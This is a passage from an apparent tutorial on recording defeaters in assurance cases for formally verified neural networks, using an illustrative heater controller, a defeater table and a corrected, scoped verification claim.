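Passing the test doesn't show that the repair works on other cases, because the repair was designed around the one being tested. The team should also hold some similar failures out of the repair and test on those, as Sotoudeh and Thakur did with their 5,466 counterexamples.

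### Recording the conflict in the safety argument

A safety argument, or assurance case, is a tree of claims. Each claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence. For the heater, the top claim is that it won't burn out, and the four links are claims beneath it. The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks developers to search systematically for defeaters, specific reasons to doubt part of the argument.

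*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules for handling defeaters. While a defeater is open, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim. An unresolved doubt about the sensor therefore leaves "the heater won't burn out" unsupported. The claim may still be true, because a heater can be safe even if the argument for its safety has a gap. A failed test, however, can directly contradict a claim.

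If the investigators confirm a defeater, the developers have to change the argument, and possibly the system. If the flaw is minor enough, they can instead explicitly accept it as a residual risk. After a change, they can mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment. They can also keep defeaters that turned out to be false alarms, in case a later reviewer has the same doubt.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale for each defeater, the assumptions behind that judgement, and how serious the defeater would be. This matters most for dismissed defeaters, because a reviewer needs to be able to check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption changes. For the heater that burned out at a reading of 1.8, the record might look like this:

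| Defeater | Status | Rationale | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier wrongly certified N | Refuted | The input was outside [0, 1], and a short calculation by hand confirms the proof | The property file matches the calculation |
| The heater ran a different file | Refuted | The hashes match, and both copies return 1.8 | Nobody replaced the file after the failure |
| The sensor was faulty | Refuted | A second thermometer gave the same reading | The two sensors don't share a fault |
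| The precondition is too narrow | Confirmed, then addressed | The original requirement included readings up to 2 | No room exceeds 2 |

All four would be severe, since each could void the guarantee.

Bloomfield and colleagues let doubt spread only upwards, from evidence to the claims that depend on it. They acknowledge the argument that it should also spread downwards, since a mistake near the top may mean that everything below it supports the wrong claim. But they hold that no calculation can determine which parts need to change. For the heater, people have to judge whether the engineer who chose the wrong upper limit also got other limits wrong.

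Once no defeaters are open, the developers can estimate how much doubt remains. The default method in Assurance 2.0 adds up the doubts about the supporting claims. In the earlier worked example, which counted the verifier's mathematics and software separately, the doubts were 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 5%. They add up to 16%, slightly more than the 15% calculated by assuming that faults are independent.

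New defeaters can appear after deployment, possibly several at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the same approach to the most capable AI models, proposes investigating the most significant ones first. If a verifier bug affected fifty certificates, this would mean starting with those whose failure could hurt someone.

### A corrected claim

"The heater's network is formally verified" was true before the burnout and misled everyone who relied on it. A corrected statement for the repaired network might read as follows, with invented names and version numbers:

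> Verifier A, version 3.2, proved that the network in heater-2.onnx (SHA-256 hash 9c41…07e2), run in single-precision arithmetic with standard rounding, returns a power of at most 1.5 for every single-precision reading from 0 to 2. Verifier B, version 1.8, confirmed the proof. We assume that the heater runs this file in that arithmetic, that the sensor reports only values from 0 to 2, and that a power of 1.5 or less can't burn out the heater. The proof doesn't cover readings outside 0 to 2 or whether the heater keeps the room at a comfortable temperature. It replaces a claim that covered readings only up to 1. A heater burned out at a reading of 1.8, and that case is now a permanent test.

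The statement separates what the verifiers proved from what people have to check by other means. An engineer can also use it to see when the proof may no longer apply. A new sensor that can report 2.1 breaks an assumption, a switch to 8-bit weights changes the arithmetic, and a bug report about version 3.2 of verifier A means repeating the proof.
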